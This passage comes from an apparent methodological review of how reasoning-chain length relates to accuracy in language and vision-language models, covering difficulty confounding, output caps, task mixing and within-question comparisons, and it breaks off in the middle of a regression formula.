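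Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite pattern. In *LongPerceptualThoughts*, Liao, Elflein and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 30,000 long reasoning chains about visual details, with self-checking and backtracking. They ran the original model 11 times on each test question and used its accuracy to split the questions into an easy half and a hard half. The trained model wrote longer responses on the hard half. These were mostly perception questions, such as counting objects or judging their positions, so the lengthening is not confined to mathematics and puzzles.

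In *Fuel Gauge*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared chain-of-thought (CoT) length with accuracy for several model families on text, image and video benchmarks. They report "a clear negative correlation between question difficulty (measured by accuracy) and CoT length". High accuracy means an easy question, so their plot must show longer chains where accuracy is lower. Only that pattern fits their explanation, which is that models reason more deeply on harder questions. Read literally, though, the quoted wording would mean that harder questions get shorter chains. The plot is also weak evidence for their explanation, because it measures difficulty only by accuracy and so shows only how length varies with accuracy.

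Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the prompt alone is enough to predict how long the chain will be. If so, sorting one run by length mostly sorts the questions, and very little of the variation comes from the model happening to reason more or less. Their predictor does not test this directly, because it is a small neural network that takes the model's internal states as input while the chain is being written and keeps updating its estimate. On an image-based mathematics test, its errors averaged 29% and 31% of the true length for two Qwen3-VL models, while guessing the average length gave errors of 68% and 80%. This shows that a partly written chain contains information about its eventual length, which is a weaker claim than that the prompt alone can predict it.

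The clearest figures for length and accuracy together come from text puzzles. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels:

| Level | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: mean tokens | Kimi K2: accuracy | Kimi K2: mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,154 | 77.1% | 10,602 |
| Easy for humans | 69.5% | 10,180 | 56.2% | 29,714 |
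| Normal for humans | 58.1% | 17,274 | 41.0% | 43,751 |
| Hard for humans | 5.7% | 19,862 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

A plot of accuracy against tokens for these runs would show accuracy collapsing at great length if it ignored difficulty level. Differences in difficulty can explain the drop even if length does no harm. The table cannot rule out that length also reduces accuracy, because it does not compare longer and shorter chains at the same level.

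Models also differ in how closely their reasoning length follows difficulty. *MentisOculi* (2026), which tests models on a set of visual puzzles, compares the number of tokens a model uses on a puzzle with the time an average person needs. For two models that were given worked visual reasoning, human time accounted for at least 98% of the variation in tokens. For Gemini 3 the figure was 68%, yet Gemini 3 performed better, especially on the hardest puzzles. Sorting responses from either of the first two models into quintiles by length would be close to sorting them by difficulty.

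### Difficulty that leaves length alone

Some kinds of difficulty lower accuracy without lengthening the chain, so they are not confounders. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* added one to four irrelevant objects to pictures. Accuracy fell but chains hardly lengthened, so the whole length curve moved down without changing much in shape. Irrelevant sentences in the text of a mathematics question, by contrast, both lengthened the chains and lowered accuracy. A test with such sentences in only some of its questions would therefore give a steeper curve.

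The causes of wrong answers point the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, used GPT-5.5 to classify the errors in 8,230 answers from a model they had trained to adjust its reasoning to the task:

| Outcome | Answers | Mean length in tokens | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,573 | 277 | 214 |
| Failure of perception | 1,758 | 242 | 216 |
| Lack of knowledge | 517 | 430 | 281 |
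| Faulty reasoning | 724 | 506 | 304.5 |

The other 658 wrong answers had mixed causes, were incomplete, or gave the wrong output after a correct chain. Perception failures make up almost half of all wrong answers, and their median length is only two tokens above that of correct answers. According to Chen and colleagues, these errors usually arise early in the chain. A model that misreads a picture may not detect the error, and so may not write more. The comparison is rough because the correct answers include both short perception tasks and longer reasoning tasks, but it suggests that much of the difficulty in multimodal questions does not make answers longer.

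On reasoning benchmarks, the same model's wrong answers generally had longer chains than its correct ones, but making the chains much shorter did not improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained one version until its chains shrank to a fixed template of about 10 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.3% on the reasoning benchmarks and from 71.2% to 68.6% on perception. The extra training may have done other damage, so the missing reasoning may not account for the whole 12-point drop, but the result is still evidence against the idea that long chains were causing the errors.

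Very hard questions do not always fall in the longest group. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, the questions that a text model always got wrong had reasoning chains of every length, while easy questions mostly had short ones. This weakens the distortion, because some questions that a model always gets wrong also lower accuracy in Q1.

### Which difficulty labels to use

Standardization and the simpler method of stratification (drawing a separate length curve for each difficulty level) both require a difficulty label for every question. How useful the correction is depends largely on where the labels come from.

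Human effort doesn't depend on any model, but people and models find different questions hard. In m2sv, all the models did worst when the roads at a three-way intersection were almost evenly spaced. Gemini 3 Pro got 59% of these right, compared with 73% for intersections with a straight road running through. People took about 15 seconds on both kinds. Strata based on human time would therefore mix them together, and if a model also writes more about the evenly spaced ones, some of the distortion would remain.

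Labels based on how the task was built, such as the number of circles, are exact and easy to obtain. They work well if the feature drives difficulty, which is worth checking. Shin and colleagues expected questions with more candidate directions to be harder, but after correcting for guessing, they found that models did best with three directions and worse with two or four, probably because three-way intersections are often T-junctions, which have a distinctive shape.

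Another model's accuracy captures what is hard for machines, including things people don't notice. Liao and colleagues used the original version of the model they had trained, which probably shares many of the trained model's weaknesses. Its accuracy is therefore a good predictor of difficulty, and it is measured separately from the answers under study. The main problem is noise, because each question gets only 11 attempts. If the boundary between easy and hard were 50%, a question that the original model gets right 60% of the time would still be labelled hard about a quarter of the time.

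Difficulty labels are circular when they are based on the same answers being analyzed. Chen and colleagues called a question easy if both their model and Qwen2.5-VL got it right, medium if only one did, and hard if neither did. They found the shortest chains on easy questions and the longest on hard ones, and concluded that their model adapts its reasoning to difficulty. But by definition, their model got every "easy" question right and every "hard" one wrong. If all the questions were equally difficult and wrong answers merely tended to have longer chains, the questions labeled "hard" would still have longer chains.

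Such labels are even worse for correcting a length curve. Accuracy would be 100% at every length in the easy stratum and 0% at every length in the hard one, whatever the true effect of length. Using only Qwen2.5-VL's answers for the labels would have avoided this without extra work. Chen and colleagues do recognize the related problem that a model's success rate alone is a poor guide to how much reasoning a question warrants. Failures of perception and knowledge also lower the rate, they warn, and more reasoning is unlikely to fix those failures.

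A milder form of circularity may affect *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), which draws separate length curves for easy, partially solvable and very hard questions. It measures each chain's length relative to the correct chains for the same question. Accuracy is high at nearly every length on easy questions and uniformly low on the hardest. Only partially solvable questions show a clear pattern, with accuracy peaking at or slightly below the average length of a correct chain. The paper concludes that length matters mainly for this middle group, which is plausible because a model has little to gain on questions it always gets right. But if the paper grouped questions by the model's own success rate, as the group names suggest, the grouping partly produces the two flat curves, because a question could hardly count as easy if accuracy on it dropped sharply at common lengths.

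### What remains inside each stratum

Even with good difficulty labels, questions that share a label still differ in difficulty. Suppose the hard stratum contains two kinds of question. The model gets the first kind right 50% of the time and the second kind 10% of the time, and chain length has no effect on either. If the second kind makes up 30% of the short chains and 70% of the long ones, accuracy in the stratum falls from 38% on short chains to 22% on long ones. A researcher who had stratified carefully would find this 16-point decline and might well attribute it to length.

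Dividing questions into more difficulty strata removes more of the distortion, but each added stratum helps less. If difficulty follows a bell curve and has a straight-line relationship with both length and accuracy, splitting the questions at the median removes about 64% of the distortion. Three equal strata remove 79%, and five remove 90%. Labels as coarse as those of Liao and colleagues would therefore leave more than a third of it, and errors in the labels would leave more. But finer strata also leave fewer answers in each cell. Five strata and five length quintiles make 25 cells, which is an average of 40 answers per cell for a test of 1,000 questions, with far fewer in the cells for easy questions with long chains.

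*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* plots length against accuracy for the hardest level of HARP, a collection of competition mathematics problems, so all the questions share a difficulty label. Shorter chains still went with higher accuracy in all three models. The paper does not attribute this to length, since problems at the same level can still differ in difficulty and subject. Researchers who can collect several answers per question can control for this better by ranking those answers against each other, which holds the question fixed without any label.

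## Cut-off answers, mixed tasks and pooled models

A plot of accuracy against reasoning length can be misleading even if every question on the test is equally hard. Some answers reach the output limit before they finish, some tests mix tasks that need very different amounts of writing, and some plots combine several models. Any of these can change the shape of the curve when length itself has no effect on accuracy.

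### Answers that hit the cap

Most test runs cap how much the model can write. A model that reaches the cap stops, usually before giving a final answer, and most scoring scripts mark the question wrong. These answers are the longest in the run, so they all fall in Q5 unless they make up more than a fifth of the test.

Suppose the cap cuts off 30% of the answers in Q5, and 70% of the rest are right. Q5 then scores 0.7 × 70% = 49%. If the model also gets 70% in the other four groups, the curve is flat and then drops by 21 points, entirely because of the cap. If a share $t$ of all answers hits the cap and the finished answers in Q5 have accuracy $a$, then

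$$\hat{p}_5 = (1 - 5t)\,a$$

because Q5 holds only a fifth of the answers. In the example, $t$ is 6%. That costs the model only about 4 points on the whole test, which a reader could easily overlook, but it is enough to put a cliff at the end of the length curve.

Some models have far more than 6% of their replies truncated. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on questions about indoor scenes. The six proprietary models had no truncated replies. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown views from a random walk through the scene, 62.8% of its replies were truncated and it scored 15.4%. When it was given only the questions, none of its replies were truncated and it scored 37.9%. It must have scored roughly 41% on the episodes it finished with the views, so its lower overall score doesn't show that the pictures made its answers less accurate.

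Liu and colleagues draw no conclusions from settings where more than 15% of replies are truncated. This rule is sensible for benchmark scores but far too lenient for a length curve, because truncated replies making up 15% of all answers would fill three quarters of Q5.

For a text model, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of the cap directly. He ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the cap:

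| Cap in tokens | Answers that hit the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Doubling the cap from 512 tokens adds only 1.14 points overall, but that gain comes from the longest answers, so in Q5 alone it would be nearly 6 points. In the 256-token row, only 40.8% of answers finished, yet 51.55% were correct, so more than a tenth of all answers were correct despite being cut off. In those cases, the model had probably given its answer before it reached the cap.

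Researchers do not agree on a cap. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* lists caps from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens that developers of text models used for the same mathematics competition.

The clearest multimodal case is the QVQ run in *Diagnosing Visual Reasoning*, which had a cap of 4,000 tokens. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, QVQ often wrote 1,000 to 2,000 tokens on easy and medium questions and over 3,000 on hard ones, close to the cap. The paper says the fall in accuracy with length is "partly due" to the cap, because answers that ran past it were typically incomplete and counted as wrong. But accuracy still declines beyond about 2,000 tokens in a second plot that leaves out the unfinished answers, so scoring them as wrong cannot explain the whole decline. The difficulty of the questions might explain the rest. Similarly, wrong answers were longer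 than right ones for nearly all the text models in *A Sober Look*, even well below the maximum length.

### Dropping the unfinished answers

Leaving out unfinished answers can change the results considerably. In *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 600 four-option visual puzzles, mostly from China's civil service examination. QVQ frequently ran past its 16,000-token context before reaching an answer. It scored 17.7%, the lowest of the seven, when invalid answers were counted as wrong, and 19.9%, the second highest, when they were left out.

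These two scores imply that about 11% of QVQ's answers were invalid. If nearly all of the invalid answers were cut off at the length limit, they would make up more than half of QVQ's longest quintile. Accuracy in that quintile would then be about 9%, even if QVQ's finished answers were equally accurate at every length.

The jump in rank is less convincing. Leaving out answers that already counted as wrong can only raise a score, yet Qwen2.5 and LLaVA-CoT score lower in the second table than in the first, so something else must have changed between the tables. All seven models also score within about 4 points of each other and below the 25% expected from guessing, so their order means little.

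Dropping unfinished answers also creates a selection problem. The answers left in the longest group are those the model finished within the cap, and they may come from easier questions. Suppose Q5 in the earlier example has 200 answers, of which 60 hit the cap and 98 of the other 140 are right. Counting the 60 as wrong gives 49%, and dropping them gives 70%. If the model could have finished all 60 and got 24 right, Q5 would have scored 61%, and neither method gives this figure. Without more information, the researcher knows only that the score would be between 49% (none of the 60 right) and 79% (all of them right).

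Removing the 60 answers also changes the groups. The remaining 940 form quintiles of 188, and the new Q5 includes 48 answers from the old Q4.

A researcher also cannot assume that the dropped questions are the hardest. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of binary addition problems, depending on the prompt format. This happened most often on problems of intermediate size, so for three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the problems grew. Leaving out the truncated responses would have raised normalized accuracy at those sizes by up to 0.58, on a scale where 1 is the usual maximum.

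A better repair is to raise the cap and let the model continue each unfinished chain from where it stopped. Asking the question again is not equivalent, because the new chain might happen to be short. A higher cap does not help with replies that fall into endless repetition, which Liu and colleagues also count as truncated. These are best plotted as a separate category. Verma recommends reporting every accuracy figure with the cap, the distribution of lengths, the share of answers that reached the cap and the model's stopping conditions. With these, a reader can at least work out how much of Q5 is unfinished.

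### Short answers that involve little reasoning

When a model declines to answer, its reply may be short and still count as wrong. Liu and colleagues let models reply that a question cannot be determined, which earns nothing if the question has an answer. GPT-6.1 Terra attempted only 60.8% of the answerable questions and scored 87.1% on those, while Claude Opus 5.5 attempted all of them and scored 79.2%. Overall, Opus got 74.0% and Terra 55.1%, so Terra scored lower mainly because it declined answerable questions. If declining takes few tokens, such replies fall in Q1, the shortest group, and make brief reasoning look inaccurate.

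Replies in the wrong format can do the same. Another model in that study, Kimi-VL, left a required field out of 602 replies. Without a rule that accepted these replies, its score on the questions without pictures would have been 6.5% instead of 33.1%. Verma applied three different rules for finding the final answer to identical outputs and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. Scores far below chance are a warning sign. In *MMR-Life*, InternVL3.5-38B got 5.59% on inductive questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. Tempting wrong options could explain part of this, but it would be worth checking how many replies contained an answer the script could extract. These failures change the shape of the curve only if they are more common at some lengths than at others. That seems likely, since a one-line reply and a 3,000-token reply tend to break the format in different ways.

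Guessing has the opposite effect, because it raises the accuracy of short answers without any reasoning. When Terra saw only the starting image and could decline to answer, it answered 1.4% of the answerable questions. When it had to answer without any image, it scored 44.2%, compared with the 28.0% expected from random guessing. On a test like this, the accuracy of Q1 depends partly on how easy the questions are to guess.

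Failures among the shortest and longest responses can produce an accuracy peak in the middle. Suppose a model's finished, readable answers are 70% accurate at every length. If a tenth of Q1 consists of refusals and unreadable replies, and 30% of Q5 hits the cap, the five groups score 63%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 49%. Someone could easily read this as evidence that a moderate length is best, although length doesn't affect the accuracy of this model's finished answers.

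### Tasks with different chain lengths

Difficulty usually makes the curve fall, but a mixture of tasks can make it rise. Suppose half of a test is mathematics with diagrams, where the model writes long chains and gets 80% right. The other half is counting small objects in crowded photographs, where it writes short chains and gets 50% right. Within each task, accuracy is the same at every length.

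| Group | Share of mathematics | Share of counting | Overall accuracy | Reweighted to half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10% | 90% | 53% | 65% |
| Q2 | 30% | 70% | 59% | 65% |
| Q3 | 50% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Q4 | 70% | 30% | 71% | 65% |
| Q5 | 90% | 10% | 77% | 65% |

Accuracy rises by 24 points from Q1 to Q5 only because the share of mathematics questions rises. If $m_g$ is that share in group $g$, accuracy is $50 + 30\,m_g$ percent. The plot would still look like good evidence that the model benefits from thinking longer. The last column applies the same reweighting as for difficulty, and the rise disappears. Task labels are easier to obtain than difficulty labels, since the researcher normally knows each question's task before running the model.

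Accuracy differs enough between real tasks for the mix of tasks in a length group to matter. On *MMR-Life*, GPT-5 gets 80.14% of the deductive questions right and 17.25% of the spatial ones. If deductive questions replaced spatial ones in a tenth of a length group, the group's accuracy would rise by about 6 points.

Mixing tasks can also make accuracy appear to fall with length. Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *MME-Reasoning* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 210 tokens on MathVista and 443 on their own logic questions. It gets 26.8% of the logic questions right, while *Diagnosing Visual Reasoning* lists its MathVista accuracy as 68.2%. Pooled results from the two tests would probably show accuracy falling with length, whatever the trend within each test.

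It is hard to know how finely to divide the tasks. The deductive questions in *MMR-Life* include finding the winning hand at poker, putting recipe steps in order and calculating how many products a stock of materials can make, which probably require chains of different lengths. Chain length can also depend on the object in the picture. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, it varied much more between classes of object than it did when the researchers added irrelevant objects. But *MMR-Life* has only 2,646 questions across 21 tasks, or about 126 per task. A separate curve for each task would have about 25 answers per quintile, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. It is more practical to reweight the answers, or to rank them within each task before combining them.

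### One point per model

Some papers plot each model's average accuracy against its average response length. Yuan and colleagues did this for ten models and found that those with longer outputs tended to score higher, with diminishing returns. They take this as a sign of "the effectiveness of extending the reasoning process". In the *MMR-Life* plot of 14 models, accuracy also rises with length, roughly logarithmically.

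The models in these plots differ in size, training data and training method as well as in reasoning length. A developer with more money and better data may well produce a model that is both more accurate and trained to reason at length. The plot would then slope upward even if the extra tokens didn't help any of the models.

Suppose accuracy changes with length by the same amount $b$ within every model, and let $\alpha_m$ stand for everything else that makes model $m$ more or less accurate. With average length $\bar{L}_m$, its average accuracy is $\alpha_m + b\,\bar{L}_m$, and the slope of the line fitted through the models is

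$$b_{\text{between}} = b + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha_m, \bar{L}_m)}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{L}_m)}$$

The second term is positive if better models also write more. For example, suppose three models average 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and score 40%, 50% and 60%. Within each model, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points for every extra 1,000 tokens. The line through the three averages still rises by 10 points per 1,000 tokens, because the differences between the models contribute 15 points. Inferring what happens within a model from averages across models is an example of the ecological fallacy.

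The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurs in practice. Within a model, responses got longer as the questions got harder, by up to 5,000 tokens for o4-mini, and accuracy fell significantly. Sorting o4-mini's answers by length would therefore probably give a falling curve, while the plot across models rises. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about molecules, plots the two relationships separately, which avoids confusing them. One plot has a point for each model. The other shows response lengths within each of the ten best models, where responses were much longer for questions the model failed on every attempt than for those it always got right.

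Ten models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the correlation were 0.6, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. Models from the same family add less information than unrelated ones.

Comparing a reasoning model with a related non-reasoning model removes some of these differences, but the result depends on which related model is chosen. Yuan and colleagues credit QVQ with a gain of 1.1 points over Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But according to *Diagnosing Visual Reasoning*, QVQ is built on the older Qwen2-VL-72B, which scores 27.5% on the same questions. QVQ scores 35.2%, a gain of 7.7 points over that model. Even this gain includes the effects of everything else that QVQ's additional training changed.

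Yuan and colleagues tested the same models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and the results were mixed. The prompt made the InternVL3 models' responses much longer. Accuracy fell from 26.4% to 25.2% for the 8B model, but rose from 28.4% to 32.7% for the 38B model and from 32.1% to 32.9% for the 78B model. With 1,188 questions, only the 38B gain is clearly larger than chance variation. All three Qwen2.5-VL models lost between 0.9 and 2.1 points, but they already tended to write out their reasoning, and the prompt hardly lengthened it.

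*MMR-Life* also has exceptions to the upward trend. QVQ and MiMo-VL-7B-RL write long responses but score only 31.14% and 28.68%. QVQ's responses may again have been cut off, but the listed inference settings do not include an output cap, so readers cannot check. Among the open models in the main comparison, those trained to think average 27.15% and the others 29.01%. Much of the upward trend could therefore reflect the gap between commercial and open systems.

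The budget experiment in *MMR-Life* is more informative about length because it compares each model with itself. Raising the thinking budget improved accuracy on analogical questions, such as matching an artist's style, but not on inductive ones, such as predicting where birds will migrate. Across the models tested, accuracy on the two kinds of question correlates at 0.97, so a model that is good at one is nearly always good at the other. If longer thinking were the main reason some models do better, a bigger budget should have helped with both.

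## Comparing several answers to the same question

Repeated sampling, which means asking one model the same question many times, removes the differences in difficulty that labels don't capture. Ten runs usually produce ten different chains, some longer than others, and often more than one final answer. The picture, wording and model are the same in every run, so if the longer chains are wrong more often, the difficulty of the question cannot be the reason.

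The spread in length depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature near zero, the ten chains would be almost identical, so there would be little to compare. Most of the studies below used values between 0.7 and 1.

### Three ways to combine many questions

Ten answers to one question are too little data, so researchers have to combine many questions without letting the differences between them back in.

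The simplest method is to rank each question's answers from shortest to longest. The researcher then averages the results of all the shortest answers, all the second shortest, and so on. If $Y_{i(r)}$ is the result of the $r$-th shortest answer to question $i$, and there are $N$ questions, accuracy at rank $r$ is

$$\text{Acc}_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_{i(r)}$$

Each question appears once at every rank, so the mix of easy and hard questions is the same at every rank. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used this method with five answers per question. It calls the set-up "natural overthinking" because the prompt asks for step-by-step analysis without mentioning a budget.

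Ranks ignore the size of the gaps. Chains of 500, 510 and 520 tokens get the same ranks as chains of 500, 1,500 and 5,000. Rescaling keeps the gaps by placing each question's shortest chain at 0 and its longest at 1:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min_j L_{ij}}{\max_j L_{ij} - \min_j L_{ij}}$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the length of answer $j$ to question $i$. The researcher then sorts the rescaled lengths into bins. One extreme chain can distort this scale. If most chains for a question have 4,000 to 10,000 tokens and one has 30,000, the 10,000-token chain lands at 0.23 and the upper bins contain a single answer. Questions also stop contributing equally to every bin, so some of the distortion from difficulty can return.

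The third method subtracts each question's mean length from its lengths and its mean correctness from its results. Statisticians call this including question fixed effects. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* did it with 16 chains per question. The correlation of what remains is

$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(L_{ij}-\bar L_i)(Y_{ij}-\bar Y_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(L_{ij}-\bar L_i)^2\;\sum_{i,j}(Y_{ij}-\bar Y_i)^2}}$$

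Two made-up questions with three answers each show what the subtraction does:

| Question | Length | Correct | Length minus mean | Correctness minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 | −200 | +0.33 | −67 |
| A | 600 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| A | 800 | 1 | +200 | +0.33 | +67 |
| B | 2,000 | 0 | −200 | −0.33 | +67 |
| B | 2,200 | 1 | 0 | +0.67 | 0 |
| B | 2,400 | 0 | +200 | −0.33 | −67 |

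The ordinary correlation between length and correctness across all six answers is about −0.33, because question B has both longer chains and fewer right answers. The products in the last column add up to zero, so the within-question correlation is 0. The other two methods give the same result, because one of the two answers is right at each of the three ranks and at each of the rescaled lengths 0, 0.5 and 1.

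Like any single correlation, this one can miss a peak in the middle. The correlation for question B alone is also zero, even though only its middle chain is right. Plotting the ranks is therefore useful even when the correlation is the main result.

Ranking gives every question equal weight, while the fixed-effects calculation gives the most weight to questions with the widest spread of lengths, which often have long chains. Taking the logarithm of length first reduces this imbalance.

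### Distracting objects and distracting sentences

The main multimodal evidence comes from *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, which introduced a test called Idis (Images with distractors). One part starts from 4,050 photographs, each with a single subject from one of nine classes, such as dog, fish or vehicle, and asks for the subject's class. An image-editing model added one to four objects to each photograph. Some suited the subject (a birdcage next to a bird), some were associated with another class (a birdcage next to a car), and some were neutral (a television). The other part has 3,152 illustrated mathematics questions, in which the researchers placed extra figures beside the diagram or inserted plausible but irrelevant sentences into the question.

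In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly identified a ray as a fish. After the editing model added a tyre to the picture, Qwen misidentified the ray as a sea slug, rated the tyre as more prominent, and answered "vehicle".

The other models were GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini and R1-OneVision-7B-RL, all open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers ranked each question's five answers by length and plotted the accuracy of each rank against its average length. They report inverse scaling, meaning that accuracy falls as reasoning chains get longer. For the photographs, each rank's accuracy is an average over 4,050 answers, so the margin of error is at most about 1.5 percentage points.

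But the curves cover a narrow range of lengths. In a separate run, the researchers drew 64 answers from Qwen for each photograph. Chains averaged between 361 and 397 tokens, with a standard deviation of 122 among answers to the same image. If the lengths are normally distributed, the shortest and longest of five answers differ by about 285 tokens on average. The curve would then run from roughly 235 to 520 tokens, so it can't show what would happen at 3,000.

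Visual distractors lowered the accuracy curve without lengthening the chains. Qwen's chains got slightly shorter, by 36 tokens, as the number of added objects rose from one to four. On the photographs, objects that pointed to another class lowered accuracy the most, and objects that suited the subject lowered it little or not at all. In a test with fixed object sizes, going from small to large objects lowered the four models' accuracy by between 1.6 and 4.6 points. On the mathematics questions, the first extra figure caused most of the drop, and tables unrelated to geometry lowered accuracy more than extra shapes did.

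The comparison with undistracted photographs is harder to interpret than the comparison between one and four objects, because image resolution also differs. The original photographs are 224 pixels a side and the edited ones are 1,024, and the study found that resolution affects both length and accuracy. The higher resolution could have shortened the chains while the first distractor lengthened them, which would hide the distractor's effect.

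Irrelevant sentences did lengthen the chains. As their number rose from one to four, Qwen's average on the mathematics questions grew from 2,558 words to 3,181. The chains show where the extra words went:

| Distractors in the mathematics questions | Chains that mention one | Mentions per chain |
|---|---|---|
| One figure | 24.7% | 4.74 |
| Four figures | 25.6% | 4.81 |
| One sentence | 94.6% | 48.6 |
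| Four sentences | 97.3% | 105.6 |

Sentences that mention a distractor account for 89% of the added words, or 41% by a stricter count of phrases. The researchers suggest that the model can easily copy text from the prompt into its chain at any point and then keeps returning to it, but seems to read the picture only once. Their attention measurements fit this explanation but cannot detect information that has already spread to other parts of the network.

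The experiment doesn't establish the study's further claim that irrelevant sentences reduce accuracy "by increasing reasoning length". The researchers added the sentences, so the sentences did cause both the longer chains and the lower accuracy. But a misleading sentence could produce a wrong answer directly and also give the model more to write about. With four added sentences, some chains also hit the limit of 8,192 tokens, which would lower accuracy among the longest answers.

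For visual distractors, the content of the chain strongly predicted the answer. When images contained more objects, Qwen named about the same number of visual details, but more of them belonged to the distractors. With objects that pointed to another class, accuracy stayed above 97% when less than a fifth of the details came from distractors and fell almost to zero when more than half did. On a separate set of bird photographs, the researchers also tried a prompt telling the models to judge by the main object's own features. Where the background was misleading, the prompt raised the accuracy of all four models by between 1.8 and 4 points. Three of them wrote shorter chains, but Intern-S1-mini's chains grew from 673 tokens to 712 and its accuracy still rose by 2 points.

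#### The number of visual tokens

The test with resized images raises the same question about cause. Qwen's chains got shorter with each increase in the number of visual tokens. Accuracy was lowest at 128 and 256 visual tokens, highest at 512 and 1,024, and slightly lower at 2,048. (These counts are probably nominal, because they match the side of the image in pixels, while token counts normally grow with area.) Because the length curves for the five sizes largely overlap, the study concludes that the number of visual tokens mainly determines where an answer falls on one shared curve.

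This may be partly right, but blur in the picture is a simpler explanation. Blur makes the subject harder to recognize, which lowers accuracy, and leaves the model more to work out, which lengthens the chain. The largest size also fits the shared curve poorly, because chains got shorter there but accuracy still fell.

Two smaller tests in the study suggest that length alone does little harm. In the first, the prompt set a maximum of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 reasoning tokens. At all three settings, the chains were much longer than with the ordinary prompt, yet accuracy was nearly the same. Accuracy should have dropped if the extra tokens caused errors. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model, was also less accurate when its chains were longer. But its high thinking budget gave lower accuracy than its low one even between chains of equal length, so something other than length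 must explain that difference.

### Shorter and longer chains in text models

Researchers have drawn more answers per question from text models, and the gaps are larger. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, took 20 answers per question from four models. For each question they compared the shortest chain, a random one and the longest. These are the averages over three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each:

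| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest chain is less accurate than a random one by 12 to 19 points. The shortest is more accurate than a random one by only 2 to 5 points in three of the four models, and with 90 problems that could be chance. The table is therefore better evidence that unusually long chains fail than that unusually short ones succeed. Hassid and colleagues left out chains that had not finished within 32,768 tokens, so unfinished answers cannot explain the longest chains' lower accuracy.

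They also split the questions into thirds by the model's success rate. LN-Super-49B averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 16,600 on the hardest. Within the hardest third, its correct chains averaged 12,400 tokens and its wrong ones 16,800. Harder questions need longer chains, but for a given question the shorter chains are more often right. These findings are compatible because the first compares different questions, while the second is roughly a comparison of answers to the same question.

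An appendix includes an exception to this pattern. In the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, correct chains were slightly longer than wrong ones for three models and the same length for the fourth.

Hassid and colleagues run several chains in parallel, stop as soon as three have finished, and take the majority answer. This was more accurate than a majority vote over all the chains, and up to a third faster. The method relies only on shorter chains being correct more often, whatever the reason.

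#### Is the shortest chain the best one?

Other studies find that accuracy first rises with length. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* ranked ten answers per question by length, using two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One model was most accurate on its second or fourth shortest answers, depending on the test, and the other on its shortest or second shortest. Accuracy then declined towards the longest answers. Answers were capped at about 8,000 tokens, which must account for some of this decline, since wrong answers on MATH, the harder test, averaged more than 6,000 tokens.

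The paper also reports that the shortest answer was already right on more than 60% of questions in every combination of model and test, and on more than 80% for the model it calls R1-Preview. These figures are weaker support for brevity than they seem, because all ten of R1-Preview's answers were right on 64% of the questions in one test and 71% in the other. On those questions, the longest answer was right as well.

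*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* drew 50 reasoning chains for each of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition and sorted each problem's chains into five bins by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. The average over all 30 problems, after rescaling, had the same shape. The paper calls the best range of lengths a "sweet spot". A later section reports one for Qwen3 and gpt-oss too. The location of each problem's peak is uncertain because each bin holds only ten chains on average.

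DeepSeek-R1 also showed the rise and fall in multiplication, but only for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. However long it reasoned, it was always right on numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always wrong beyond 12. This resembles the peak that *To Think or Not to Think* reports for partially solvable questions, which it defines as those a model gets right 25% to 75% of the time. That result comes from 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models. Tests on Gemma 4 models and a small DeepSeek model gave broadly similar curves, though some were less clear.

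#### One answer from each of several models

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, applied fixed effects to data in which each model answered each question only once. The largest comparison used H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, with six reasoning models and human volunteers. The regression is

$$\log t_i = \beta c_i + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon_i$$

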